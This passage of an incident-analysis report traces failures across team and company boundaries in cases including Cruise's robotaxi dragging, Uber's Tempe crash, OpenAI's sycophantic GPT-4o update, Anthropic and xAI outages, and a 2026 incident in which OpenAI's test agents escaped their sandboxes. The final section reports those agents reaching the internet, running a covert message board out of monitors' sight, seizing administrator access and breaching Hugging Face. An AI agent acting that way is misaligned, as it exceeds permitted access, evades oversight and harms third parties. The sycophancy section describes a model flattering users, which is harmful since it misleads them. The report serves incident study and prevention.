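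The written reports went wrong in a different way. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report that NHTSA requires within a day of a crash. Company policy required approval from the deputy general counsel, whose view had been recorded in the notes of the morning call. The reviewers changed several phrases, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. For the ten-day report, the paralegal sent colleagues one message asking whether there were any updates to the incident and any news of the pedestrian. One colleague replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions and reported no updates.

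NHTSA nevertheless learned of the dragging from the video that Cruise sent on the afternoon of 3 October, so the omissions harmed Cruise's legal position more than they limited what the agency knew. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Two months later, in a deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a further $500,000.

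The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Its order gave two reasons: the car's behaviour raised doubts about how Cruise's other cars would act around an injured pedestrian, and Cruise had not disclosed the car's second movement. Full disclosure would have removed only the second reason. The DMV might still have suspended the permits, though perhaps for a shorter time, and Cruise might have kept more goodwill.

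### The chain in a table

The table applies steps 3 to 7 to the main events.

| Event | Layer | Boundary | Kind of failure | If it had gone right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads a frontal impact as a side impact | Technical | None visible | Not a handoff failure | Emergency stop, no dragging | High |
| Map labels the lane edge wrongly | Data | Unknown: the public record does not identify who made or checked the map | Unknown | The car accepts its position and stays there | Medium |
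| Car moves off without human approval | Technical and oversight | Car's designers to remote contractors | Person warned cannot act | No dragging, if the contractors had held the car still | High |
| Contractors' observations do not reach the crisis team promptly | Oversight | Contractors to Cruise | Information lost | Leaders learn sooner; little else changes | Medium |
| Press staff keep using the "complete stop" line | Oversight | Cruise to journalists | Not a handoff failure: leaders chose it | The public learns of the dragging on 3 October, not 6 October | High |
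| Fleet stays on the road | Oversight | Engineers to senior leaders | Not a handoff failure: the warning arrived | Three weeks' less exposure to the same defect in California | High |
| Briefings to NHTSA and the DMV omit the dragging | Oversight | Cruise to regulators | Nobody owns the task; assumptions differ about what a video explains | One of the DMV's two reasons disappears | Medium |
| One-day report omits the dragging | Oversight | Legal team to paralegal, then to NHTSA | Disputed | No false report; NHTSA's knowledge changes little | Medium |
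| Ten-day report finds no updates | Oversight | Colleague to paralegal | Assumptions differ | The paralegal asks again, and may correct the report | Low |

Whether this incident supports the claim that harm arises at handoffs depends on which harm is considered. The failed briefings matter a great deal in explaining the loss of the permit. For the injury, the record shows one relevant boundary, between the people who designed the car to move off by itself and the people who watched it. Another may have contributed to the map error.

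### Fault trees, AcciMap and CAST

Three established methods would arrange the same facts differently. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s to study the controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with AND where all are necessary and OR where any one is enough. For the dragging, the tree is short:

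D = B AND S AND L AND W

The dragging required all four of these conditions: a person was beneath the car, the software read the impact as coming from the side, the map labelled the lane edge wrongly, and the car was allowed to move without human approval. Exponent called the misread impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but by its own account the car would have stayed put if only one of these errors had occurred. The ranking therefore reflects a judgement about which error designers should expect and guard against. Koopman justifies that judgement on the grounds that maps will always contain some errors and a car has to cope with them.

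A tree also allows some arithmetic. If the map error is independent of the collision, the probability of a dragging is

P(D) = P(B) × P(S given B) × P(L) × P(W)

The second term matters because S is much more likely when B is true, since a person under or just in front of the car is hard for the lidar to see. Multiplying the ordinary rates of B and S would therefore underestimate the risk. P(W) was 1 by design, and setting it to 0 would have prevented the dragging regardless of the other terms.

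Fault trees are poorly suited to the events of the following day. A tree can include "The DMV was not told" as a box, but it has no natural place to show why a lawyer who knew the fact approved a report that omitted it, or that a message's meaning changed between sender and reader.

Rasmussen designed AcciMap for such questions. It places people and events on the levels of his control hierarchy, with physical events and equipment at the bottom, and draws arrows from each condition to whatever it influenced. For Cruise, the upper levels would include the company's expansion plans and the division of powers among three regulators, and the lower levels would include the contractors, the frozen video and the car. The map makes it hard to end the analysis at the last person who handled the problem. Its weakness is that an arrow can stand for an order, a piece of information or a vague pressure,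 so two analysts can draw the same arrow and mean different things. Someone tracing handoffs should therefore label each arrow with what passed along it.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Nancy Leveson's method for investigating accidents with her STAMP model. The investigator draws the control structure and works out what each controller was responsible for, what it did, what picture of the situation it acted on and why its actions made sense at the time. The investigator then looks for weaknesses in the whole structure, such as poor communication or changes that nobody reviewed.

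CAST is the best of the three at finding links that should exist but don't. At Cruise, it would show that the remote assistants had no regular way to pass information to the crisis team, and that nobody was responsible for checking what a regulator had understood. It also needs the most evidence. Few public records explain what a support agent or a paralegal believed at the time, and an analyst without interviews may guess. CAST doesn't produce probabilities or rank the causes it finds.

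A practical order is to start with a fault tree for the seconds in which the harm happened, then use a CAST-style control diagram for steps 2 and 3, and finish with an AcciMap to show the result to people who have not read the files.

### A framework for AI agents

These methods predate software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and bank accounts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed a framework that sorts the causes of incidents involving agents into three groups. System factors come from development and include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available in a particular use. Cognitive errors are breakdowns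 in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. These errors are the most immediate causes of an incident, and system and contextual factors help to produce them.

In one example from Ezell and colleagues, a customer support agent normally looks up a buyer's past orders before giving advice. Sometimes a limit on the number of requests blocks the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. With only a log of the conversation, this would look like a bad answer from the model, so investigators would also need the log of tool calls to see the blocked request. The framework therefore links each suspected cause to the evidence that could test it: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

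The cognitive categories also help describe the first few seconds of the Cruise incident, although the car was not an agent of this kind. It failed to observe most of the pedestrian's body, misunderstood where the impact had been, decided to pull over, and carried out that decision correctly. This description is more precise than "the car malfunctioned", and each part suggests a different repair.

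The framework is much less useful for the hours that followed. It works well for explaining why an agent did something, but its groups have no obvious place for who received a complaint or who could withdraw the product. An investigator can use it to fill in the technical rows of the table, then return to steps 3 to 5 to cover the people involved. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the groups can also overlap. A badly specified reward, for example, is part of the system but also expresses the task. They advise choosing whichever group best helps to find a remedy.

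### The death in Tempe

In the other much-studied robotaxi case, the important failures came before the crash. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The car's maker, Volvo, had built in emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving. Uber had also programmed its system to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms.

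The only remaining safeguard was the operator behind the wheel, who was looking at a phone. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan at the time.

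Carl Macrae's 2022 study looked further into the organisation. According to Richards and colleagues, it found structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (knowledge-related) and cultural sources of risk. Many of these would not appear in a timeline that began on the night of the crash.

A handoff, as defined here, crosses an organisational boundary, so the moment when a driver has to take over from the car doesn't count as one, even though people would ordinarily call it that. In Tempe, the handoff happened earlier, between the engineers who relied on an alert operator and the managers who were supposed to make sure there was one. Tempe also weakens the suggestion that a safety driver would have protected the pedestrian in San Francisco, because a safety driver helps only if somebody has made it realistic for that person to pay attention for hours while nothing happens.

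### Where two analysts could disagree

Sidhu and colleagues explain that the AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The Cruise case offers good examples of such disagreements, which have different causes.

One disagreement is about which standard to judge the car by. In a blog post, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, about when she landed in its lane. It compared the car with human drivers, who take more than a second to react, and judged that they would probably have hit her too. Koopman compared the car with what its makers promise, and he pointed to earlier clues. The car had tracked the woman as she stopped in traffic, and its cameras captured the Nissan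 hitting her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. An analyst who accepts Koopman's standard will add a row to the chain for the Cruise car's initial impact, which an analyst using the human standard would leave out. Koopman's case is stronger for a safety investigation, because its purpose is to find out what the car could have done better.

Another question is whether the remote assistants, who were contractors, count as part of Cruise. Koopman writes that they "seemed to know of the dragging essentially immediately". Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any employee knew that night, apart from the field contractor's images. The evidence about the assistants consists of a colleague's interview notes. According to the notes, one assistant saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet, and another saw the car already pulling over. Neither account proves that anyone understood she was underneath.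 The lawyers could not question the two assistants, because Cruise had since laid off staff and neither agreed to an interview. Fortune (2024) also reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. This row should therefore be rated "medium" at most.

The hardest disagreement concerns intent. In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel wrote that the evidence so far did not establish that staff had set out to mislead regulators. The criminal charge that Cruise later accepted does include intent, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The two may be compatible, because the lawyers' finding rested largely on the attempts to play the video in the briefings, while the charge concerned the written report, and a company may accept a charge partly to avoid a trial. But they lead to different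 codes. A better briefing would fix the problem if the paralegal never heard the omitted fact, and an agreed reading of the rule would fix it if the lawyers thought that the form covered only the collision itself, as some told Quinn Emanuel. Neither would help if someone wanted the fact left out.

An analyst's background also affects how they code an incident. Luu, an engineer who summarised the report, thinks the behaviour it condemns is normal in the technology industry, and probably more open than that of most large technology companies. Someone from aviation might code the same silence as a serious breach.

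To measure such disagreements, two analysts should work from the same documents without consulting each other. They first list the handoffs separately. If one lists 12 and the other 10, and 8 appear on both lists, they have found 14 in all and agree on 57% of them. They then combine the lists and each classify every item. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who both choose "information lost" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

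κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of items on which the two analysts agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each code. Suppose they classify 20 handoffs and agree on 14, so p_o is 0.70. The first analyst codes 10 as "lost information", 4 as "differing assumptions", and 2 each as "no owner", "unable to act" and "not a handoff failure". The second uses the same codes 8, 6, 2, 2 and 2 times. Then p_e = (10×8 + 4×6 + 2×2 + 2×2 + 2×2) / 400 = 0.29, and κ = 0.41 / 0.71, or about 0.58. That is well above the 0.31 that MIT's reviewers reached on severity, but the analysts still disagree on 6 of the 20 handoffs.

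Analysts need to code several incidents before the raw agreement between them means much. In a table of nine rows, a single changed code moves it by 11 percentage points, and rows from one company on one day are not independent. Analysts should publish their original codes as well as the agreed ones, and note whether each dispute came from missing evidence, an unclear definition or a different standard of conduct. More documents can settle disputes over missing evidence, and a better codebook can settle disputes over definitions. Where analysts applied different standards of conduct, readers need to see both answers.

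## Tracing failures between data, model and product teams

Cruise's lawyers could read the company's internal messages and interview its staff, but when an ordinary software update goes wrong, outsiders usually get only a short postmortem from the company. Knowing how companies divide the work of building an AI product, and where those divisions tend to cause trouble, makes such a postmortem easier to understand. Two groups of researchers, one at Google and one led from Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed practitioners about these divisions in the early 2020s, when most of the teams they met were training their own models.

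### Data cascades

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people building AI for fields such as health, farming and wildlife conservation in India, the United States and four African countries. They call compounding events in which problems with data cause damage later "data cascades". A data cascade starts in the data layer but need not cross an organisational boundary. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The slowest cascades took two or three years to appear.

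The researchers sorted the cascades by what triggered them. The last column below is this report's interpretation of their examples.

| Trigger | Share of interviewees | Example | Boundary involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real world differed from the training data | 54.7% | Weather shifts a traffic camera, and the model stops detecting violations | Usually not |
| Developers lacked knowledge of the field | 43.4% | A model predicts where poachers will strike, using records that leave out most attacks | Often: the patrollers knew better |
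| Partners had different incentives | 32.1% | Data collectors forget to reset a GPS app, which records every hour instead of every five minutes | Yes |
| Documentation between groups was poor | 20.8% | Collaborators change the format of medical robotics data, and four months of collection go to waste | Yes |

Each percentage is the share of people who reported that kind of cascade, so it doesn't measure how often projects go wrong. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one person could report several kinds. Still, the most commonly reported trigger usually didn't involve a handoff, and poor documentation, the most obvious kind of handoff failure, was reported least often.

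The cases about incentives don't fit well into the four kinds of handoff failure used so far. A startup founder told the researchers about a health worker in India who had stopped taking care over data because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of its quality. The worker knew what to do and could have done it, so neither a clearer form nor more authority would have helped. In a few projects, though, high payments led people to collect too many examples of some kinds, which skewed the data. Anyone tracing a data cascade should therefore note what each side gained from doing the work well.

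### Between data scientists and software engineers

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers work together. Problems clustered around three tasks: agreeing what the product should do, obtaining training data, and fitting the finished model into the product. Practitioners complained most about training data.

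All four kinds of handoff failure appear in these interviews. Information went missing when one team changed a shared data source without telling the model team that relied on it. Teams made different assumptions about the meaning of ordinary words such as "performance", which data scientists may use for accuracy and engineers for response time. Often nobody was responsible for testing the whole product. Model teams thought their job ended when they delivered an accurate model, and several product teams had no plan for testing the product with the model inside it. Many model teams also knew that their data was inadequate but had too little influence to get better data. One interviewee was told to build a model from a spreadsheet with 50 rows.

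Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected telemetry, the data a product sends back about how it behaves in use. The other 17 would probably have learned of a cascade when a customer reported it.

The study does not show that work fails more often between teams than within them. The researchers asked about collaboration, so they heard about its problems. They also found data scientists working in isolation inside single teams, including a team of eight, and colleagues on the same team who misunderstood each other's vocabulary. In several organisations they could interview only one person, so they heard only one side's account.

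Nahar and colleagues recommend a written agreement between the teams on the quantity and quality of data, with automatic checks that flag changes in the data. In the invented hospital case, such an agreement could have required the contractor to announce its new labelling guide. Organisations that had built such monitoring strongly endorsed it, but the study did not measure whether it reduced failures.

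### Building on someone else's model

Many developers now start with a model that another organisation trained. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 such developers and a survey of 86, and compares their concerns with 874 entries in the AI Incident Database. It excludes strictly safety-critical software, which already has its own engineering rules. Most developers understood that a model could leak data, behave badly or help someone do harm, but they often did too little about these risks while preparing a project and choosing a model. They complained of poor documentation and a lack of concrete guidance.

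A model team inside a company can ask who changed the data. But when someone downloads a model from a public site such as Hugging Face, the people who trained it may not know who that person is, so the documentation is often the only communication between them. If the trainers later find a flaw, they may have no list of people to warn.

Better documentation would not prevent every failure that Gao and colleagues describe, since these developers knew about the general risks and still checked too little. The 874 incidents cannot show how often each problem leads to harm, because a database entry may describe the bad output but seldom records what the developer had read before choosing the model.

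### OpenAI's sycophancy update

Company postmortems can extend this analysis, because each describes how a particular failure got past several checks. Most lack the detail needed for the full procedure used for Cruise, but four questions are enough for a first reading: what changed, which check passed, which signal conflicted with that check, and who decided.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), raises concerns about mental health and emotional reliance but does not report injury to any particular person.

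The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

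Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can do this in combination. Suppose training scores each answer as

R = w × (main signal) + (1 − w) × (user approval)

Suppose a model's reward is a weighted average of a main signal, with weight w, and user approval, with weight 1 − w. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. When w is 0.8, the honest answer earns the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.58. The flattering answer earns more once w falls below 0.625, and at 0.5 it leads by 0.70 to 0.60. If w starts at 0.8, three changes that each lower it by 0.1 would therefore pass when tested separately, but together they would train the model to flatter.

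OpenAI tested the combined model before launching it. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back, but launched it because the users in the trial had liked it.

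The launch was a poor decision but not a handoff failure, because the testers' unease reached people who had the authority to wait. Those people trusted the numbers more, and OpenAI now calls the decision to launch "the wrong call". The testers' warning was also vague, and a company would release very little if it stopped every release whose tone someone disliked.

An earlier handoff, from research to release testing, had failed. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but their work had not yet led to a test in the release process. Nobody was responsible for turning the research into a test, or at least nobody had finished doing so.

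It is less certain that such a test would have stopped the launch. OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and it used its deception and hallucination tests more to track progress than to hold back a release. It might have treated a bad sycophancy score the same way. To prevent the harm, OpenAI needed both the test and a rule that a bad result could block the launch, and it promised both afterwards.

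The other parts of the chain are harder to classify. The way the reward signals combined was a technical fault, and OpenAI does not say whether different teams had made the changes. It also uses "we" for the researchers, the testers and whoever approved the launch, so readers can't tell who within the company made each decision. Once the update was out, the company acted fairly fast. Staff watched early use for two days, changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old model on Monday.

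### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

Anthropic's trouble in August and September 2025 is a hard case for anyone who thinks that failures happen at handoffs. Three separate faults in the systems that run its Claude models made some answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's postmortem:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4.
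- A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates a model's code for the chips, disturbed the step that shortlists likely next words. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The routing error began on 5 August and worsened from 29 August, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public log of the incident. The company opened its investigation in the first week of September, about four weeks after the error began.

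Internal checks did not catch the faults promptly. Anthropic found them only after many users had complained, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The complaints were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms, on different hardware and at different rates. Some users saw stray characters in answers, others saw slightly worse code, and most saw nothing wrong.

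Simple arithmetic suggests one reason why evaluations could miss this. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of test questions correctly, and 70% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 16% of requests go astray, the overall score falls by only 1.6 percentage points. On a test of 500 questions, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 points, so the drop would look like chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by comparing two runs on fresh questions, Anthropic would need about 10,000 questions in each run. And 16% was the share in the worst hour, for one model. A test whose requests all went to healthy servers would have found nothing, however long it was. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, and evaluations in more places, which would help with both problems.

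A smaller, more exact test might have caught the compiler bug. Mike Hearn, commenting on the forum Hacker News, pointed out that the test for the bug only printed the output, and that Anthropic seemed to have no unit tests, which automatically check one component against a known answer. Unit tests do not depend on averages, so they can expose an error that a general quality score would hide.

All three faults are best coded as technical faults, because nothing in the public record suggests that one team knew about any of them and failed to tell another. The compiler came from outside Anthropic, so its bug did cross an organisational boundary, but that alone does not make it a failed handoff. Otherwise every defect in a bought or borrowed tool would count as one, and the handoff claim could hardly be false. A better test is whether Anthropic would still have received the bug if the supplier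 had told it everything it knew. It would have, if nobody had noticed the bug.

The users' complaints make a better argument, because they had to get from the public to Anthropic's engineers. Developers were posting examples widely by late August. A quicker route might have shortened the faults, though it would not have prevented any of them. The benefit would have been limited for the routing error, which was at its worst for only about a week. The public record does not show when the first useful complaint reached an engineer, so this row should be marked "unknown".

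One remedy that doesn't involve handoffs is to run a model on fewer hardware platforms, which leaves fewer combinations where a fault could go unnoticed. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and has to check every change on each. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether that flexibility was worth the drawbacks for development speed and customers.

### The same company, seven months later

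Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code, its programming tool, in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes.

One change was a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Its tests had shown that this made answers slightly worse but waits much shorter. Users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The people who made this decision had the relevant test results, so it was not a handoff failure.

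Another change, on 26 March, contained a bug. The program was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again on every turn after that, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. The code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and trial use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company.

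On 16 April Anthropic also added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no loss of quality, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and the company removed the instruction four days after release.

The reasoning bug comes closest to a handoff failure. It lay where three parts of the system met, and Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 found it when later given all the relevant code. The original reviewers may have lacked information that colleagues elsewhere had. But Anthropic does not say that different teams owned the three parts. The older Opus 4.6 missed the bug in the same exercise, so a lack of skill could also explain why the reviewers missed it.

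In 2025 Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive, but in the 2026 case neither evaluations nor internal use reproduced the problems at first, and Anthropic again credits users with making the diagnosis possible. The 2025 promises concerned the servers and the 2026 faults were in the product, so the promises may have worked where the company applied them. One of its new promises is that more staff will use exactly the version the public gets, which addresses a gap between builders and users.

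### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on his social network, X. xAI attributed both of Grok's 2025 incidents to changes in the chatbot's instructions or the code around them.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an xAI employee changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. xAI said the change was unauthorised and broke company policy (Newsday, 2025). In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process.

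If xAI's account is right, the employee had the relevant information and deliberately avoided the check, so better communication would not have prevented the failure. The remedy is a technical lock that rejects any change to the prompt until a second person approves it. xAI promised measures like this and began publishing its prompts.

In February, Grok had received an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation. So three months before the May incident, xAI knew that one person could change the prompt alone. If nobody had the job of closing that gap, a handoff failed between the people who dealt with the February incident and the people who controlled access to the prompt. The public record does not show whether anyone had that job.

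The July incident was worse. Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks, some of them unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to code that fed into the bot restored instructions the company had retired. The update was live for 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. The bot therefore became hostile in hostile threads.

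Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress that the cause was "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider reported. She wrote that the fault lay in the layer connecting Grok to X, that the model itself had not changed, and that xAI carried out extensive evaluations before any update. These claims could all be true if xAI evaluated the model but not the finished bot, a gap Nahar and colleagues found where nobody was responsible for testing the whole product. This is a guess about xAI, because Lim's published remarks do not identify the tests that the July update passed. Lawmakers had asked in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) what checks the company added after May and whether its tests before either update had shown signs of trouble.

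A rival explanation is xAI's deliberate change to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend. The new instructions were to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact, which credits The Verge. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the change and the complaints about it on the morning of 8 July. If these instructions contributed to the posts, part of the cause was a decision by people who knew what they were asking Grok to do.

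The timing gives xAI's account some support, since the worst posts appeared after the code update and not straight after the weekend's changes. But the new instructions resemble one of the retired lines, and the two could have strengthened each other's effects. To separate those effects, xAI could test the bot with both changes, with each one alone, and with neither. The company says it ran experiments to find the lines responsible. Its statement, as quoted by Engadget, includes no result for the weekend's instructions, so the cause should remain "disputed".

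The remedy promised in May might not have covered the July fault. Requiring review before employees edit the prompt does not prevent a code update from reactivating an old prompt, unless the reviewers also see the full instructions that the bot will receive.

### Why the count depends on the rule

Testing the PRESENCE claim, that most serious incidents contain a failed handoff, on cases like these requires a rule for what counts as a failed handoff. A strict rule would count a handoff only if the record shows that it failed and that repairing it would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. Of the four incidents in 2025, only OpenAI's comes close to meeting this rule, and even there, the result of the missing test would also have had to be grounds for blocking a release. A loose rule would count any defect inherited from a supplier, any review that someone avoided and any complaint that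 took weeks to reach an engineer. All four incidents could qualify under this rule if the reactivated instructions in July passed between teams.

The same facts could therefore support any share from none to all. Most of this range comes from team boundaries that the companies did not describe. An analyst who guesses at these boundaries will find the pattern they expected, so the count should record each one as "unknown", and the counting rule should appear beside the total.

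## Tracing warnings inside a lab: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

The Anthropic and xAI postmortems don't make clear where one team's work ended and the next team's began. OpenAI disclosed more about the July 2026 incident, in which software agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report gives the times of many of the agents' actions to the minute and mentions several occasions when staff noticed something wrong. It rarely identifies those staff, but it has enough detail for readers to trace the warnings from late May to the attack and see where some of them stopped.

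The test measured how well the models could attack software. Agents worked on problems from the ExploitGym benchmark, each in an isolated environment that should have kept it off the internet and away from the other agents. Some got out, and between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and an internal-only research model, which did most of the damage. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents they were, and describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

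### What staff noticed, and when

The trouble began during training on 12 May, when an agent could not reach a file it needed. It left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. OpenAI had not intended these agents to communicate. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May some agents were also using the service to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI's technical report covers this in one sentence and does not identify the team or anyone it told.

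On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. They had apparently not discovered the administrator access, which OpenAI first reports finding on 5 July.

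The service failed late on 4 July because the agents were using it heavily. After an alert on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with the known weaknesses blocked, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. By OpenAI's account, the leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

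Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring never alerted the researchers running the evaluation.

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were attacking the company's own systems. The responders saw no connection with Hugging Face at first, but a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform. When OpenAI asked about the credentials, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.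 OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

Another warning became public two months later and does not appear in OpenAI's account. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack. The employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

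The table shows the number of days to 11 July, when the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. "Not stated" means OpenAI's published accounts do not include this information.

| Signal | Who received it | Their power to stop the evaluation | What was not passed on | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' emails about weak monitoring | Top executives | Very probably had it | Nothing, as far as anyone has reported | "Months" |
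| Message board and internet access, late May | An unidentified internal team | Not stated | Both observations, to the leaders of the July response | About 46 |
| Security alert, 27 June | On-call responders | Not stated; they gave advice | The board's existence, to the same leaders | 14 |
| Outage and alert, 4–5 July | Leaders of the incident response | Could take the service offline; who approved the restart is not stated | Unknown | 6 |
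| Agents online again with a new board, 8 July | Nobody | None | The whole signal | 3 |
| Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | OpenAI staff, who replied as customers | Not stated | The OpenAI server name in Hugging Face's evidence, until 20 July | 5 days too late |
| Security alert, 19 July | Security responders | Had it, and used it | Nothing, as far as anyone has reported | 8 days too late |

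Even after the last alert reached people who could act, at 12:03 UTC, responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store and took control of one of the company's machines.

### Where information stopped

Two groups at OpenAI had seen the message board before 5 July, but the leaders who handled the outage that day had not heard of it. This is the best-documented handoff failure in the incident, and OpenAI has little reason to invent such an embarrassing admission. OpenAI's shorter account, the blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), mentions the May observation but omits the 27 June alert from its 16-entry timeline. Someone who read only the blog post would conclude that just one group had known about the board, almost six weeks before the leaders handled the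 outage, and would not learn that responders had also found it only eight days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* cover the June alert, but they rely on OpenAI's technical report, so the only account of the alert is still OpenAI's own.

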